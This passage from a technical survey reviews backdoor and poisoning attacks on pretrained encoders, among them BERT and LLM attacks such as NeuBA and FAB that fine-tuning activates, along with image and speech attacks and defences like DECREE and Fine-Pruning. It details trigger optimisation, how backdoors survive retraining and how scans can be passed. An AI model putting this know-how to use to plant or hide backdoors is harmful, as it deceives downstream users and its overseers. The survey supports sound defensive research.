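Spreading the vectors more evenly helped considerably, but the best version's triggers still could not produce about a third of DBpedia's labels, even though there were more triggers than labels. Training can spread the vectors evenly in the released encoder, but the user's fine-tuning then changes the representations and sets the decision boundaries.

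### Success rates and the choice of trigger

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested NeuBA with six triggers on three two-class language tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting toxic posts and detecting spam. With BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, the attack success rate for each label was between 91.9% and 100%. Performance on clean inputs never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points.

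These are averages over five fine-tuning runs, and some include a run that did far worse than the others. For negative sentiment with BERT, the mean was 93.05% and the standard deviation was 13.69 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, one run must account for most of the shortfall. Four runs close to 100% and one at about 66% would fit these figures.

The figures also use the best trigger for each label. Shen and colleagues instead averaged over all six triggers in the released NeuBA model and got a success rate of 31.0%. One trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time, and none of the other five succeeded more than 29.8% of the time. With the same six trigger words, their own attack averaged 78.3%. Both sets of results can be right, because an attacker who can test the triggers on the finished system needs only one good trigger per label.

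In most of their experiments, Shen and colleagues measured how many times they had to insert a trigger to change the label, instead of the success rate. A single word has less effect in a long text, so a success rate based on one insertion would depend heavily on length. One insertion was always or almost always enough for short film reviews. Amazon reviews needed about two with most kinds of trigger, and the long emails in one spam collection needed about six.

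Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got a similar ranking when they fine-tuned tampered BERT models on nine tasks for *Patronus*, a paper on detecting and removing such backdoors. NeuBA's success rate ranged from 11.2% to 87.9%, compared with 0.4% to 30.9% for models without a backdoor. The stepped and corner vectors succeeded at least 78.0% of the time on eight tasks, but only 58.6% and 35.4% of the time on the ninth, a spam task.

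### What fine-tuning did to the triggers

In these language experiments, the users retrained the encoder along with the classifier. Such retraining had removed Yao's latent backdoor from image models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survives because fine-tuning changes a large encoder only slightly and the user's texts rarely contain the trigger. It may also survive because an attack that uses a preset vector tolerates more change in the representations. Yao's attack needed triggered images to stay close to one particular class. Here, the representations of triggered texts can drift, and the texts will still get the same label as long as their representations drift together and stay on one side of the classifier's boundary.

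The amount of fine-tuning data affected the backdoor more than the length of training. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one tampered model on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers were unaffected by small datasets but began to weaken at 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. When they trained for 25 epochs on a dataset of fixed size, the triggers weakened a little at first and then held steady. They point out that most public text classification datasets have fewer than 100,000 examples, which means few users could remove the backdoor this way.

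The two groups got different results for triggers that also occur in the user's data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that such words made much worse triggers than absent words, with an average success rate below 20% on the spam task. In Shen's experiments, "the" worked after fewer than two insertions on average, even though it occurred about 40,000 times in the fine-tuning data. But words related to the task needed many more, with 8.4 insertions for "great" and 14.8 for "bad". Shen and colleagues suspect that learning to judge sentiment changes how the model treats sentiment words but not most other words. They also found that "the" activated the backdoor only when a text contained enough copies of it, so the clean reviews may have done little to break the link between the word and the preset representation.

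NeuBA's success rate also fell considerably as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. However, high rates could harm accuracy on clean inputs.

### TransTroj and the return to a known target class

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, criticise preset vectors for missing the class the attacker wants. When they plotted one encoder's representations of CIFAR-10 images, none of NeuBA's vectors fell among the dog images, but dog pictures from the internet did. Du's coverage results support the criticism with much more data.

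Their own attack, TransTroj, therefore goes back to reference inputs. They tested it on image encoders, not language models. Its aim is to make triggered images hard to tell from clean images of the target class by their representations, and they split this aim into two requirements. With *s* for cosine similarity and *r* for a reference input, as before, the requirements are

*s(f₀(T(x)), f₀(r)) > ε₁* and *s(f(T(x)), f(r)) > ε₂*,

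where *ε₁* and *ε₂* are thresholds. Wang and colleagues call the first pre-indistinguishability, because it must hold before the attacker changes any weights, and the second post-indistinguishability.

The attacker meets them in two stages. The trigger is a faint pattern *p* over the whole image, with a limit on how much it may change each pixel. Let *φ* be the average representation of about ten reference images under the honest encoder. The first stage keeps the encoder fixed and searches for the pattern that maximises

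the average of *s(f₀(x + p), φ)*

over unlabelled images *x*. The second stage keeps the pattern fixed and changes the encoder's weights to maximise

the average of *s(f(x + p), φ) + λ s(f(x), f₀(x))*,

where *λ* sets how strongly clean images must keep their old representations. The loss printed for the second stage lacks the minus signs that would make minimising it increase these similarities, presumably by mistake.

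Yao's attack had the same two stages, but TransTroj needs no labels for its training images, and its trigger covers the whole picture instead of one corner. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the backdoor should survive fine-tuning. One is that the first requirement does not depend on planted weights, so the user's training has less to erase. The other is that if triggered images already resemble the target class, the user's own pictures of that class help preserve the link. Tests with weaker patterns fit this explanation, because when they allowed smaller changes to each pixel, the search could no longer bring triggered images close to the target, and the success rate fell considerably.

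In tests of TransTroj, three altered encoders were each fine-tuned in full on six image tasks. The attack success rate was at least 91.5% in all 18 combinations and at least 99.3% with a vision transformer. BadEncoder, designed for encoders that stay fixed, never exceeded 0.5% on the transformer, though it reached 81.3% on pet breeds with another encoder. NeuBA's rates ranged from 2.9% to 82.0%. TransTroj usually changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but lowered it by about 3.5 points on pet breeds with two of the encoders.

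One trigger also worked on several tasks. A trigger for sunflowers, leopards or kangaroos succeeded at least 97.2% of the time on each of three datasets that include those classes. In an encoder with five backdoors, each for a different class and task, every backdoor succeeded at least 98.2% of the time.

A TransTroj trigger for dogs is meant to work only if "dog" is among the user's labels, whereas NeuBA's attacker does not need to name a class. TransTroj is more reliable partly because its attacker knows more about the user's labels. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe TransTroj, their own attack, as fully task-agnostic and NeuBA as only partly so.

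### Disrupting a task without choosing its output

A preset vector can also disrupt a classifier regardless of which label the vector gets. If every triggered input has the same representation, the classifier must give them all the same label, which is correct only for the inputs that belong to that class. In a task with ten equally common classes, accuracy on triggered inputs would fall to 10%. The attacker needs only one vector and does not need to know the labels. Steering the classifier to a chosen label is harder, because the vector must also fall in the region the classifier assigns to that label.

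Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a tampered BERT to pick out names of people, places and organisations. A trigger lowered accuracy on these names from 98.5% to 0%, mostly because the model stopped treating them as names. The attacker had not chosen that outcome and could not use the trigger to make the model label a person as a place, for example.

Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, attack speech encoders, which users adapt to tasks as different as transcription and speaker recognition. They argue that no target label could make sense across all these tasks, so the attacker should aim only to make the representation useless. The trigger is an everyday sound, such as a siren or a barking dog, that plays at any point during the recording.

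The attacker trains the encoder so that one of its layers outputs a vector of ones whenever the trigger sound is present. For clean recordings, the attacker imitates the encoder's original training, in which it learned to predict which group of similar sounds a hidden stretch of audio belonged to. The original groups are often not public, so Yun and colleagues recreate them by clustering the unmodified encoder's outputs.

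The table shows how a siren affects nine tasks that use the HuBERT encoder. The equal error rate is the error rate when a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

| Task | Measure | Honest encoder, with siren | Altered encoder, no siren | Altered encoder, with siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
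| Transcribing words | Word error rate | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Transcribing phonemes | Phoneme error rate | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Spotting keywords | Accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Identifying the speaker | Accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Verifying the speaker | Equal error rate | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Tracking who speaks when | Error rate | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |
| Classifying intent | Accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
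| Translating speech | BLEU | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Recognising emotion | Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |

The siren did little harm with the encoder that had no backdoor, so the damage comes from the backdoor rather than the noise. Some information remained, since the backdoored encoder still reached 34.7% on emotion recognition, where guessing among the four classes would give about 25%. The backdoor also lowered accuracy without the siren, from 81.9% to 76.9% for identifying speakers in clean recordings.

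None of these numbers measures the attacker's control over the output. The siren ruins a transcript but does not insert a sentence the attacker chose. In speaker verification, an attacker cannot tell from the higher error rate whether the siren will make the system accept a stranger or reject the rightful user.

The choice of vector hardly mattered for disruption, although it largely determines whether an attacker can steer a classifier. When Yun and colleagues replaced the vector of ones with random vectors, the word error rate was still between 92.2% and 97.3%. The choice of layer mattered more, because some users build on a mixture of all the encoder's layers, and a trigger that affects only the last one leaves useful information in the others. When the researchers tied the siren to the last layer, the word error rate was 96.2%, but speaker identification was still 74.3% accurate.

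They also adapted Shen's method to speech. The word error rate was 59.4% with the siren and 14.2% without it, so the adapted method disrupted transcription less than their own attack when the siren was present and reduced accuracy more on clean recordings.

The trigger also worked when played through the air. The researchers played speech and the siren from separate loudspeakers, each a metre from a laptop's microphone. The altered model got 82.7% of words wrong, compared with 24.8% for an unaltered model under the same conditions. This test is more realistic than inserting a word into a text file because the attacker does not edit the recording.

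Full fine-tuning with enough data largely removed the effect. Yun and colleagues normally used 10 hours of labelled speech to adapt the encoder for transcription. When they trained all the weights for much longer on 80 hours or more, the word error rate with the siren dropped below 20%. An attacker who planted the backdoor with twice as much audio regained some of the effect against users who fine-tuned on up to 60 hours, but not against those who used more. The researchers tested this only for transcription, the one task in their set with that much labelled speech.

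## Backdoors that survive retraining of the whole model

Full fine-tuning removed Yao's latent backdoor and, with enough data, most of the effect of Yun's siren. Since 2022, several groups have designed attacks against users who retrain the whole model. In most of these, the backdoor is inactive in the released model, and the user's fine-tuning activates it.

### Why triggered images miss the target class

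An attack on a frozen encoder only has to bring the representations of triggered images close to those of the target class once. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder, which shifts both sets of representations and may separate them.

Fine-tuning can disable a backdoor even if the encoder responds to the trigger as before. Suppose the encoder multiplies an image *x* by a matrix *W*, and the trigger adds a pattern *δ* to the image. The triggered image's representation is then *Wx + Wδ*. Say the encoder puts pandas at (1, 0) and the target class at (0, 1), and *Wδ* is (−1, 1), so a triggered panda lands exactly on the target class. Training on clean images changes *W* only in the directions of those images, so if *δ* is perpendicular to all of them, *Wδ* stays at (−1, 1). But fine-tuning usually spreads the user's classes apart. If pandas move to (2, 0) and the target class to (0, 2), a triggered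 panda lands at (1, 1), halfway between them. If they move to (3, 0) and (0, 3), it lands at (2, 1), which is closer to the pandas, so it is classified as a panda again.

A real trigger overlaps with ordinary image content, so fine-tuning also changes the response to the trigger. In *Hibernated Backdoor*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) compared retraining only the classifier with retraining the encoder as well. They fine-tuned a model with a BadNets backdoor on a tenth of its clean training data. The attack success rate was 44.4% when they trained only the final dense layers and 20.8% when they trained every layer. For Saha's hidden-trigger attack, the rates were 62.5% and 22.8%. The task stayed the same in these tests, and a new task would probably change the encoder more.

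### Earlier attacks that fine-tuning activates

Ning and colleagues wanted ordinary training to teach the model the backdoor. Let *u* be the gradient of the loss on clean images and *v* the gradient that would teach the backdoor. If *u* and *v* point in similar directions, training also teaches the backdoor. Sleeper Agent relies on the same principle, but its attacker aligns the gradients by altering the training images. Ning's attacker cannot change the user's images and instead alters the model's weights so that *u* points in a similar direction to *v*.

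They do this by maximising the mutual information between the two gradients, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. This does not quite match the goal, because if *v* were always exactly −*u*, the mutual information would be high but training on clean images would weaken the backdoor. The method still worked well when the attacker's data came from a similar distribution to the user's. Fine-tuning on only 100 clean images of handwritten digits raised the attack success rate from almost zero to 98%, and on three harder datasets it reached between 90.2% and 99.0%.

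Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, simulated the user's fine-tuning directly. Their attack on language models, FAB, has no trigger in the input. Once the user has fine-tuned the model, it starts to misbehave on ordinary requests, for instance by inserting a brand name into its answers. If *θ* stands for the released weights, *ft(θ)* for the weights after simulated fine-tuning and *A* for the attack loss, the attacker minimises

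*A(ft(θ))*.

This is a nested optimisation. By the chain rule, its gradient is

*J*ᵀ ∇*A(ft(θ))*,

where *J* describes how a change in the starting weights carries through to the final ones. *J* has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, so Gloaguen and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. In effect, they find the change that would help at the end of training and make it at the start.

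If a model has one weight, *θ*, with fine-tuning loss (*θ* − 2)²/2 and steps of size 0.1, ten steps shrink any change in the starting weight to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its original size. Under the shortcut, the change would keep its full size. The error here is only in size, but in a large model some changes shrink more than others, so the direction can be wrong too.

The attacker still has to run the simulated fine-tuning before every update, and short simulations had little effect. When the user fine-tuned on medical questions, the brand name appeared in 0.9% of answers after an attack that simulated 5 steps and in 35.3% after one that simulated 25. Adding random noise to the weights during the attack took little compute and helped prepare for different outcomes of fine-tuning. With 50 simulated steps, the noise raised the rate from 11.9% to 40.1%, but with noise and no simulation the rate was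 only 0.2%.

Gloaguen and colleagues report results that vary a great deal with the user's choices, although they call the attack robust to those choices. In a repeated test on the medical questions, the rate was 43.6% with the default settings, 0.6% when the user doubled the learning rate, and 4.8% when the user cut it to a fifth. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the attack weakens when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour, and that the tests covered only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

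FAB did not benefit from data resembling the user's. An attacker who simulated fine-tuning on the same medical dataset as the user achieved 2.1%, while one who used general instructions achieved 40.1%. Jin and colleagues nevertheless list FAB among attacks that assume the user's task is similar to the original one. They adapted FAB and Ning's attack to images to compare them with their own attack.

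### Poison-then-Hide and its simulated outcomes

Jin and colleagues designed Poison-then-Hide to target a user who downloads what looks like an ordinary ImageNet encoder, adds a new last layer and retrains the whole model on clean data. Even an attacker with that data could not predict the final weights *θ′* exactly, because they also depend on the new layer's random starting values and the order of the training images. Jin and colleagues therefore treat *θ′* as a random outcome of fine-tuning.

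Ideally, the attacker would choose the released weights *θ* and the trigger *δ* to minimise

the expected value of *ℓ(t, F_θ′(x + δ))*,

where *F_θ′* is the user's finished model, *t* the target class and *ℓ* the classification loss. This is again a nested problem, since *θ′* depends on *θ* through the user's training. It also has an average over all the ways that training might turn out.

Jin and colleagues split the problem into stages. They first fine-tune the clean encoder several times on their own data for the same kind of task, which gives *K* surrogate models *F₁* to *F_K*. They then search for a faint pattern over the whole image that works on all of them. The main part of the search minimises

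(1/*K*) Σ_k average of *ℓ(t, F_k(x + δ))*.

The logarithm in the usual classification loss favours triggers that work on every surrogate. If a trigger gives the target class a probability of 0.99 in one surrogate and 0.05 in another, the losses are 0.01 and 3.00, which average 1.50. A trigger that gives the target class a probability of 0.6 in both has an average loss of 0.51.

The surrogates stay fixed during this search, so the attacker needs only a few full training runs. Xi and FAB's attackers must repeat at least some simulated training during the search. The whole procedure took between 30 minutes and 6 hours on one graphics processor. The drawback is that the surrogates start from the clean encoder, while the user starts from a tampered one that did not exist when the attacker chose the trigger.

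In tests on house numbers, a trigger fitted to a single surrogate was unreliable. Adding more surrogates helped, with most of the improvement coming by the fifth. The attack also worked better when the surrogates were well trained. Five varied surrogates gave an attack success rate of 50.8%, but the rate was 38.3% when the surrogates had seen only a tenth of the data and 25.8% when the attacker cut their training short.

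Jin and colleagues also derive a condition under which success on a surrogate carries over to the user's model. Let *d₀* be the distance between the two models' starting weights, *ρ* the largest difference between their gradients, *η* the step size and *L* a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. After *T* steps, the distance between the weights is at most

(1 + *ηL*)^*T* × *d₀* + (*ρ*/*L*) × [(1 + *ηL*)^*T* − 1].

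The final classifier is certain to predict the target class if that class's margin in the surrogate is larger than a multiple of this distance. Only one surrogate has to meet this condition, which is a good reason to vary them.

However, the bound grows exponentially with the number of training steps. With *ηL* = 0.01, *d₀* = 0.1 and *ρ*/*L* = 0.05, it is 0.36 after 100 steps and more than 3,000 after 1,000 steps, so it is unlikely to guarantee anything for a training run of ordinary length. Jin and colleagues say that their theory does not explain why fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor, and that the experiments are the main evidence.

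### Learning the user's task in advance

Once the trigger is fixed, the attacker trains the encoder to minimise a weighted sum of

- the loss on clean images from the expected task, with their true labels,
- the loss on triggered images labelled *t*, and
- penalties for moving away from the original model.

A final stage makes the backdoor inactive in the released encoder until the user fine-tunes it.

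Jin and colleagues consider the loss on clean images critical. Through it, the encoder learns the user's task before the user trains the model, so the backdoor forms among the same features that the user's training will rely on. They argue that this makes the backdoor harder to erase by fine-tuning without damaging those features. Pang's test of the latent backdoor is consistent with this idea, since the backdoor survived full retraining when the model had already learned the user's task.

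To test the explanation, the researchers saved copies of a ResNet-50 at different points while they planted a backdoor for RESISC, a collection of aerial scenes in 45 classes. The encoder learned the trigger much sooner than the task. The attack success rate was above 90% when clean accuracy was still about 20%. They then fine-tuned each copy as a user would. Copies with higher clean accuracy before fine-tuning tended to have a higher attack success rate after it, with a correlation of 0.54.

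A correlation of that size leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. The more accurate copies had also trained for longer on triggered images, so the test does not fully separate the effect of learning the task from that of more exposure to the trigger.

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor even if the encoder has learned the task. In Ning's attack, the encoder also learned the aerial scenes, reaching a clean accuracy of 68.1%, but the attack's success rate after fine-tuning was only 12.3%. The choice of trigger mattered too. When Jin and colleagues replaced their trigger with Yao's trigger, random noise or a wave pattern, the attack could still reach a high success rate while the attacker was planting the backdoor, but fine-tuning largely erased the effect.

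### Results by attack success rate and by flip rate

The experiments covered six datasets and four encoder architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2). CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were used only for the encoders' original training, and the other four datasets were used for the user's task in the main tests.

Jin and colleagues report success rates of up to 97%. That figure comes from ResNet-50 on Camelyon17, the two-class set of tissue images, where FAB and Ning's attack also reached 97%. Roughly half the images belong to the target class, "no tumor", so even a trigger with no effect would have a success rate of about 50%.

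Poison-then-Hide clearly outperformed earlier attacks on RESISC. With ResNet-50, its success rate was 87.1%, compared with 22.4% for FAB, the best earlier attack. With CLIP, its success rate was 60.4%, while the earlier targeted attacks were at about 2%, the rate expected by chance. On house numbers, it had practically no advantage, at 54.1% compared with 53.8% for Ning's attack and 52.3% for FAB.

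In those tests, the attacker and the user had different images from the same collection. Jin and colleagues then tested larger differences between the attacker's and the user's data. For Camelyon17, they tested the user's model on images from a hospital whose data had not been used to fine-tune it. For aerial scenes, the attacker had RESISC and the user had UC Merced, a separate collection with 21 classes. The table gives results for ResNet-50, with 95% confidence intervals for the flip rates.

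| Attack | Camelyon17, attack success rate | Camelyon17, flip rate | UC Merced, attack success rate | UC Merced, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.9% | 71.8% ± 12.3 | 94.1% | 87.5% ± 1.6 |
| Ning and colleagues | 88.3% | 63.3% ± 16.2 | 19.0% | 12.3% ± 7.5 |
| FAB, adapted to images | 87.8% | 58.3% ± 18.2 | 25.3% | 17.9% ± 6.6 |
| Latent backdoor | 57.0% | 1.9% ± 0.7 | 5.4% | 0.1% ± 0.1 |

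On UC Merced, Poison-then-Hide scores far higher than the other attacks on both measures. On Camelyon17, scores are lower when measured by flip rate. The latent backdoor falls from 57.0% to almost zero, Poison-then-Hide drops by about 20 points, and Ning's attack drops by about 25.

On Camelyon17, the confidence intervals for the flip rates of Poison-then-Hide and FAB overlap, so they do not show which attack is better. Jin and colleagues also compared the attacks in ten matched pairs of runs, which removes some of the variation between runs. By the ordinary success rate, Poison-then-Hide scored 3.6 points higher than FAB with ResNet-50, a small but statistically significant difference. With CLIP, it scored 6.8 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

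Newer encoders were harder to attack. On UC Merced, the flip rate was 48.9% with CLIP and 39.7% with DINOv2, but no earlier targeted attack exceeded 5.3% with either encoder. Jin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes CLIP's representations more than ResNet-50's.

### How much the planted weights contribute

The attacker fits the trigger to models fine-tuned from a clean encoder, so the trigger might also work on a user's model that nobody has tampered with. Chen and colleagues found this for one of the optimised triggers in contrastive learning. Jin and colleagues do not report testing the trigger on a user's model fine-tuned from the clean encoder.

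Their other results are mixed. On house numbers, the success rate stayed between 54.9% and 62.3% whether the attacker added the trigger to 1% or 20% of the training images. One would expect this if the trigger itself caused most of the successes and the planted weights contributed little. That would also explain why three quite different attacks had nearly the same success rate on that dataset, if they used the same trigger or similar ones.

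On aerial scenes, the planted weights seem to matter much more. Jin and colleagues gave the user clean, correctly labelled copies of the 919 images that the attacker had added the trigger to. The flip rate was 99.6% with none of these copies in the user's data, 6.4% with three quarters of them, and zero with all of them. If the trigger could fool any model trained on aerial scenes, adding a few hundred ordinary photographs should not have stopped it from working.

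The amount of user data made less difference in Jin's experiments. An attacker with 3,000 house-number images still had a success rate of 55.3% against a user with about 200 times as many. Shen's word triggers, by contrast, stopped working when the user fine-tuned on 512,000 reviews. This may be because Jin's attacker had taught the encoder the user's task in advance and Shen's had not, but the models and kinds of data also differed.

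### What the attacker still has to know

Jin's attacker does not know the user's last layer, training images or final weights, but must anticipate the kind of task and the meaning of the target class well enough to collect suitable images. In the tests on aerial images, both collections include the target class, "parking lot". Jin and colleagues describe the attack as "task-conditioned" and do not claim that it transfers to unrelated tasks.

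The researchers also found that the backdoor mostly stopped working when the style of the images changed, even though the labels and their meanings stayed the same. The attacker prepared a ResNet-18 for photographed house numbers, with the digit two as the target. After the user fine-tuned on house numbers, the flip rate was 45.2%, but it dropped to 1.1% when the researchers tested the same models on handwritten digits. When the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, the flip rate was 0.04%, although the model classified 99.4% of clean digits correctly. By the ordinary measure, the attack's success rate would still have been 10.4%, because about a tenth of the digits are twos.

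The attack can work even when the user does not retrain every weight. In a single run, the user trained only 2.5% of the parameters using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The attack's success rate on house numbers was 55.0%.

### Dormant Backdoor, an attack without the user's data

Two other attacks rest on very different assumptions. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker neither knows the user's task nor has data from it. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has data similar to the user's and that the user adapts the model in one particular way.

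| Attack | Data the attacker holds | What the user trains | Attack success rate in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | A separate dataset for the same kind of task | The whole model | 54.1% to 97.8% |
| Dormant Backdoor | ImageNet | Usually small matrices added to CLIP | 99.2% to 99.7% |
| BadBone, with ResNet-50 | Different images from the user's dataset | A border around each image | 96.9% to 99.2% |

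Dormant Backdoor follows the nested problem more closely than Poison-then-Hide does. Before each update, the attacker simulates several steps of fine-tuning on ImageNet, starting from the current tampered weights *θ*. If *θ′* stands for the weights after those steps, the attacker adjusts both *θ* and the trigger to lower

*ℓ(t, F_θ′(x + δ))* + *λ ℓ(y, F_θ′(x))*,

together with a term that keeps the released model's behaviour normal. Here *y* is the correct label and *λ* sets the balance. The gradient passes back through the simulated steps, as in *MetaPoison*, whereas FAB skips that part of the calculation.

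Li and colleagues argue that the attack works on unknown tasks because most users fine-tune in similar ways, and because a concept such as "dog" has a similar representation in every dataset. They tested it on datasets of general objects, flowers, food, pets and scenes. The success rate was at most 0.6% before fine-tuning and at least 99.2% afterwards. These datasets have many classes, so images that already belonged to the target class can only have raised the rates slightly.

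Most of these tests were easier for the attacker than Jin's, because the user had only 16 images per class and adapted CLIP with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place. Li and colleagues report one result for full fine-tuning, a success rate of 96.5%. In that test, the attacker appears to have had images from other classes of the same dataset, because the test varies a default setup whose result matches the one reported for general objects under that condition. The result therefore does not show how an attacker who has only ImageNet would do against full fine-tuning.

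The nested search, which simulates the user's training, also contributed less to the backdoor's survival than the paper's explanation suggests. Without it, the success rate after fine-tuning was still 94.3%. The search seems to have mattered mainly for keeping the backdoor inactive before fine-tuning, when the trigger worked 0.3% of the time with the search and 85.0% without it.

The claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the task is hard to reconcile with the choice of target. Li and colleagues always targeted the first class of the user's dataset, but they do not explain how a trigger made with ImageNet alone makes the model predict the first class in a dataset of flowers. If the attacker chose the class by its name, the attacker knew at least one of the user's labels. If the target was a general concept, the attack could produce the intended label only if that concept was among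 the user's labels. Li and colleagues also do not test the trigger on a clean model after fine-tuning, so how much of the effect comes from the trigger alone is unknown here too.

### BadBone, which needs a learned prompt and a trigger

In BadBone, the user keeps the model frozen instead of retraining it. Visual prompt learning learns a pattern, often a border, to add to every image. The model was trained on ImageNet, so a fixed table assigns one ImageNet class to each of the user's classes. If *g* adds the pattern to an image *x*, *f* is the frozen model and *m* is the table, the user's classifier is *m(f(g(x)))*.

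The backdoor should work only when an image has both the border learned by the user and the attacker's trigger, a small white square. The attacker does not know which border the user will learn. Yang and colleagues therefore alternate between learning a border for the current model, as the user would, and changing the model's weights so that it assigns images with that border and the trigger to the target class.

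They present this as a nested optimisation in which the outer problem chooses the border and the inner problem chooses the poisoned weights. In reality, the attacker releases the weights first and the user then learns a border for them, so the border belongs in the inner problem. The order makes little difference to their algorithm, because it holds one side fixed while it improves the other and never calculates how the border would respond to a change in the weights.

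With ResNet-50, the attack success rate was 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 99.2% on house numbers and 96.9% on satellite images. On an untampered model with a learned border, the same trigger succeeded 10.7% to 23.0% of the time, so the tampering caused nearly all of the effect. When the user learned a prompt that was a patch at a fixed position instead of a border, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97.3% with ResNet-18.

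The tampered model was also much better at the user's task. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.6% to 91.0% because the attacker, as in Poison-then-Hide, had already trained the model on that task, here using the other half of the same dataset. The tampered model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to 72.0%.

Yang and colleagues tested two attackers with less suitable data. One used STL-10 to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier and had a success rate of 97.64%. They report the same figure for an attacker with CIFAR-10 data, so one of the two may be a copying error. The other used photographs of faces and had a success rate of 79.3%, but no user would keep the resulting classifier, because its clean accuracy was only 11.5%, hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

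Of the three attackers, BadBone's knows the most about the final classifier. The model stays frozen, the attacker knows the task, and the user is supposed to follow the attacker's table of classes, which leaves only the prompt unknown. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the user chooses another table.

The attack took about 11.5 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, even though ResNet-18 is a small model. Learning the borders took less than an hour, and changing the model's weights took the rest. Simulating the user took little compute because the user trains so little. An attacker who expects full fine-tuning has to simulate training the whole model, which takes more compute, so Jin and colleagues do it only a few times and FAB's attacker uses short runs.

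## Checking and cleaning an encoder before use

A user who downloads an encoder can scan it for a backdoor, or assume it has one and try to remove it. Both are harder than with a finished classifier, because a defender who checks the encoder before the classifier is built has to work without knowing that classifier, as the attacker did.

### Trigger inversion and the missing label

Bolun Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse in 2019 to check finished classifiers by trigger inversion. The defender takes each label *c* in turn and searches for a small patch that would make the classifier *F* give that label to any image. With *T(x)* for the image *x* with the patch on it and *m* for the mask that marks the pixels it covers, the search minimises

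average of *ℓ(c, F(T(x)))* + *λ* ||*m*||₁,

where ||*m*||₁ is the area of the patch and *λ* sets how strongly the search prefers small ones.

If a label has a backdoor, a much smaller patch is enough. Suppose the best patches for five labels cover 55, 58, 60, 65 and 10 pixels. The median is 58 and the median distance from it is 3 pixels, so the 10-pixel patch, at 48 pixels below the median, is a clear outlier.

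Running Neural Cleanse on a classifier built from the encoder works only if the classifier has the label that the attacker chose. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 encoder, using a picture of the digit one as the target, and built three classifiers on it. An anomaly score above 2 indicates a backdoor. The score was 2.18 for house numbers, 1.23 for the everyday objects in STL-10 and 1.49 for traffic signs. Only the house-number classifier had a label for the digit one. A defender who relies on this method therefore has to guess the attacker's task and obtain labelled data for it.

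The two classifiers that passed were not necessarily safe, since the encoder still gives triggered images almost the same representation.

### DECREE and the search for a patch that makes images alike

Feng and colleagues turned this property into DECREE, a test that needs no labels. They took 1,024 images from CIFAR-10 and measured the average cosine similarity between their representations. Adding the trigger to the images raised the similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 with a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 with a backdoored one.

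The defender does not know the trigger, so DECREE searches for the smallest patch with this effect. It solves

minimise ||*m*||₁, subject to average of *s(f(T(x)), f(T(x′)))* > 0.99,

where *x* and *x′* range over pairs of images and *s* is cosine similarity. The search never specifies where the representations should end up, only that they should end up together. In the printed version, the mask marks the pixels to keep, so minimising it would make the patch as large as possible. Jin and colleagues minimise the covered area in their own implementation, which is presumably what Feng and colleagues meant.

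DECREE then divides the size of the patch by the largest possible size for that input, and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. Roughly, an encoder fails the test if a patch covering less than a tenth of each picture makes the encoder's outputs for all pictures similar. For example, a 10-by-10-pixel square covers 9.8% of a 32-by-32-pixel picture.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 with backdoors, which they planted with Jia's attack or with Carlini and Terzis's poisoned captions. DECREE detected 330 of the 333 and raised a false alarm on two of the clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose backdoors targeted captions about the digit one. The scan took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder, while training a house-number classifier for Neural Cleanse to examine took an hour. DECREE also worked without the encoder's training data, when the researchers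 used STL-10 images to scan encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

These rates are for strong backdoors with small, fixed triggers. For attacks with a target image, the researchers kept only encoders whose attack success rate was at least 99%. They found that DECREE may miss triggers that cover the whole picture, such as CTRL's, and backdoors from Saha's poisoned images. When they built an encoder to pass the scan, it passed, but its attack success rate on STL-10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

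DECREE does not handle text, because its search relies on changing values gradually, which is possible with pixels but not with words. For language models, Zhao and colleagues developed Patronus, which aims to detect and remove the kind of backdoor that Shen's group and NeuBA planted in BERT.

### Fine-Pruning and distillation

Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method by Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, removes the neurons that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. It builds on a finding in *BadNets*, which Dolan-Gavitt and Garg wrote with Tianyu Gu, that some neurons in a street-sign network fired only when the trigger was present. The defender needs some clean images but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

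Distillation trains a new encoder (the student) to imitate the suspect one (the teacher) on clean images. It does not require identifying which neurons are responsible for the backdoor, and the student is never trained directly on the teacher's response to the trigger.

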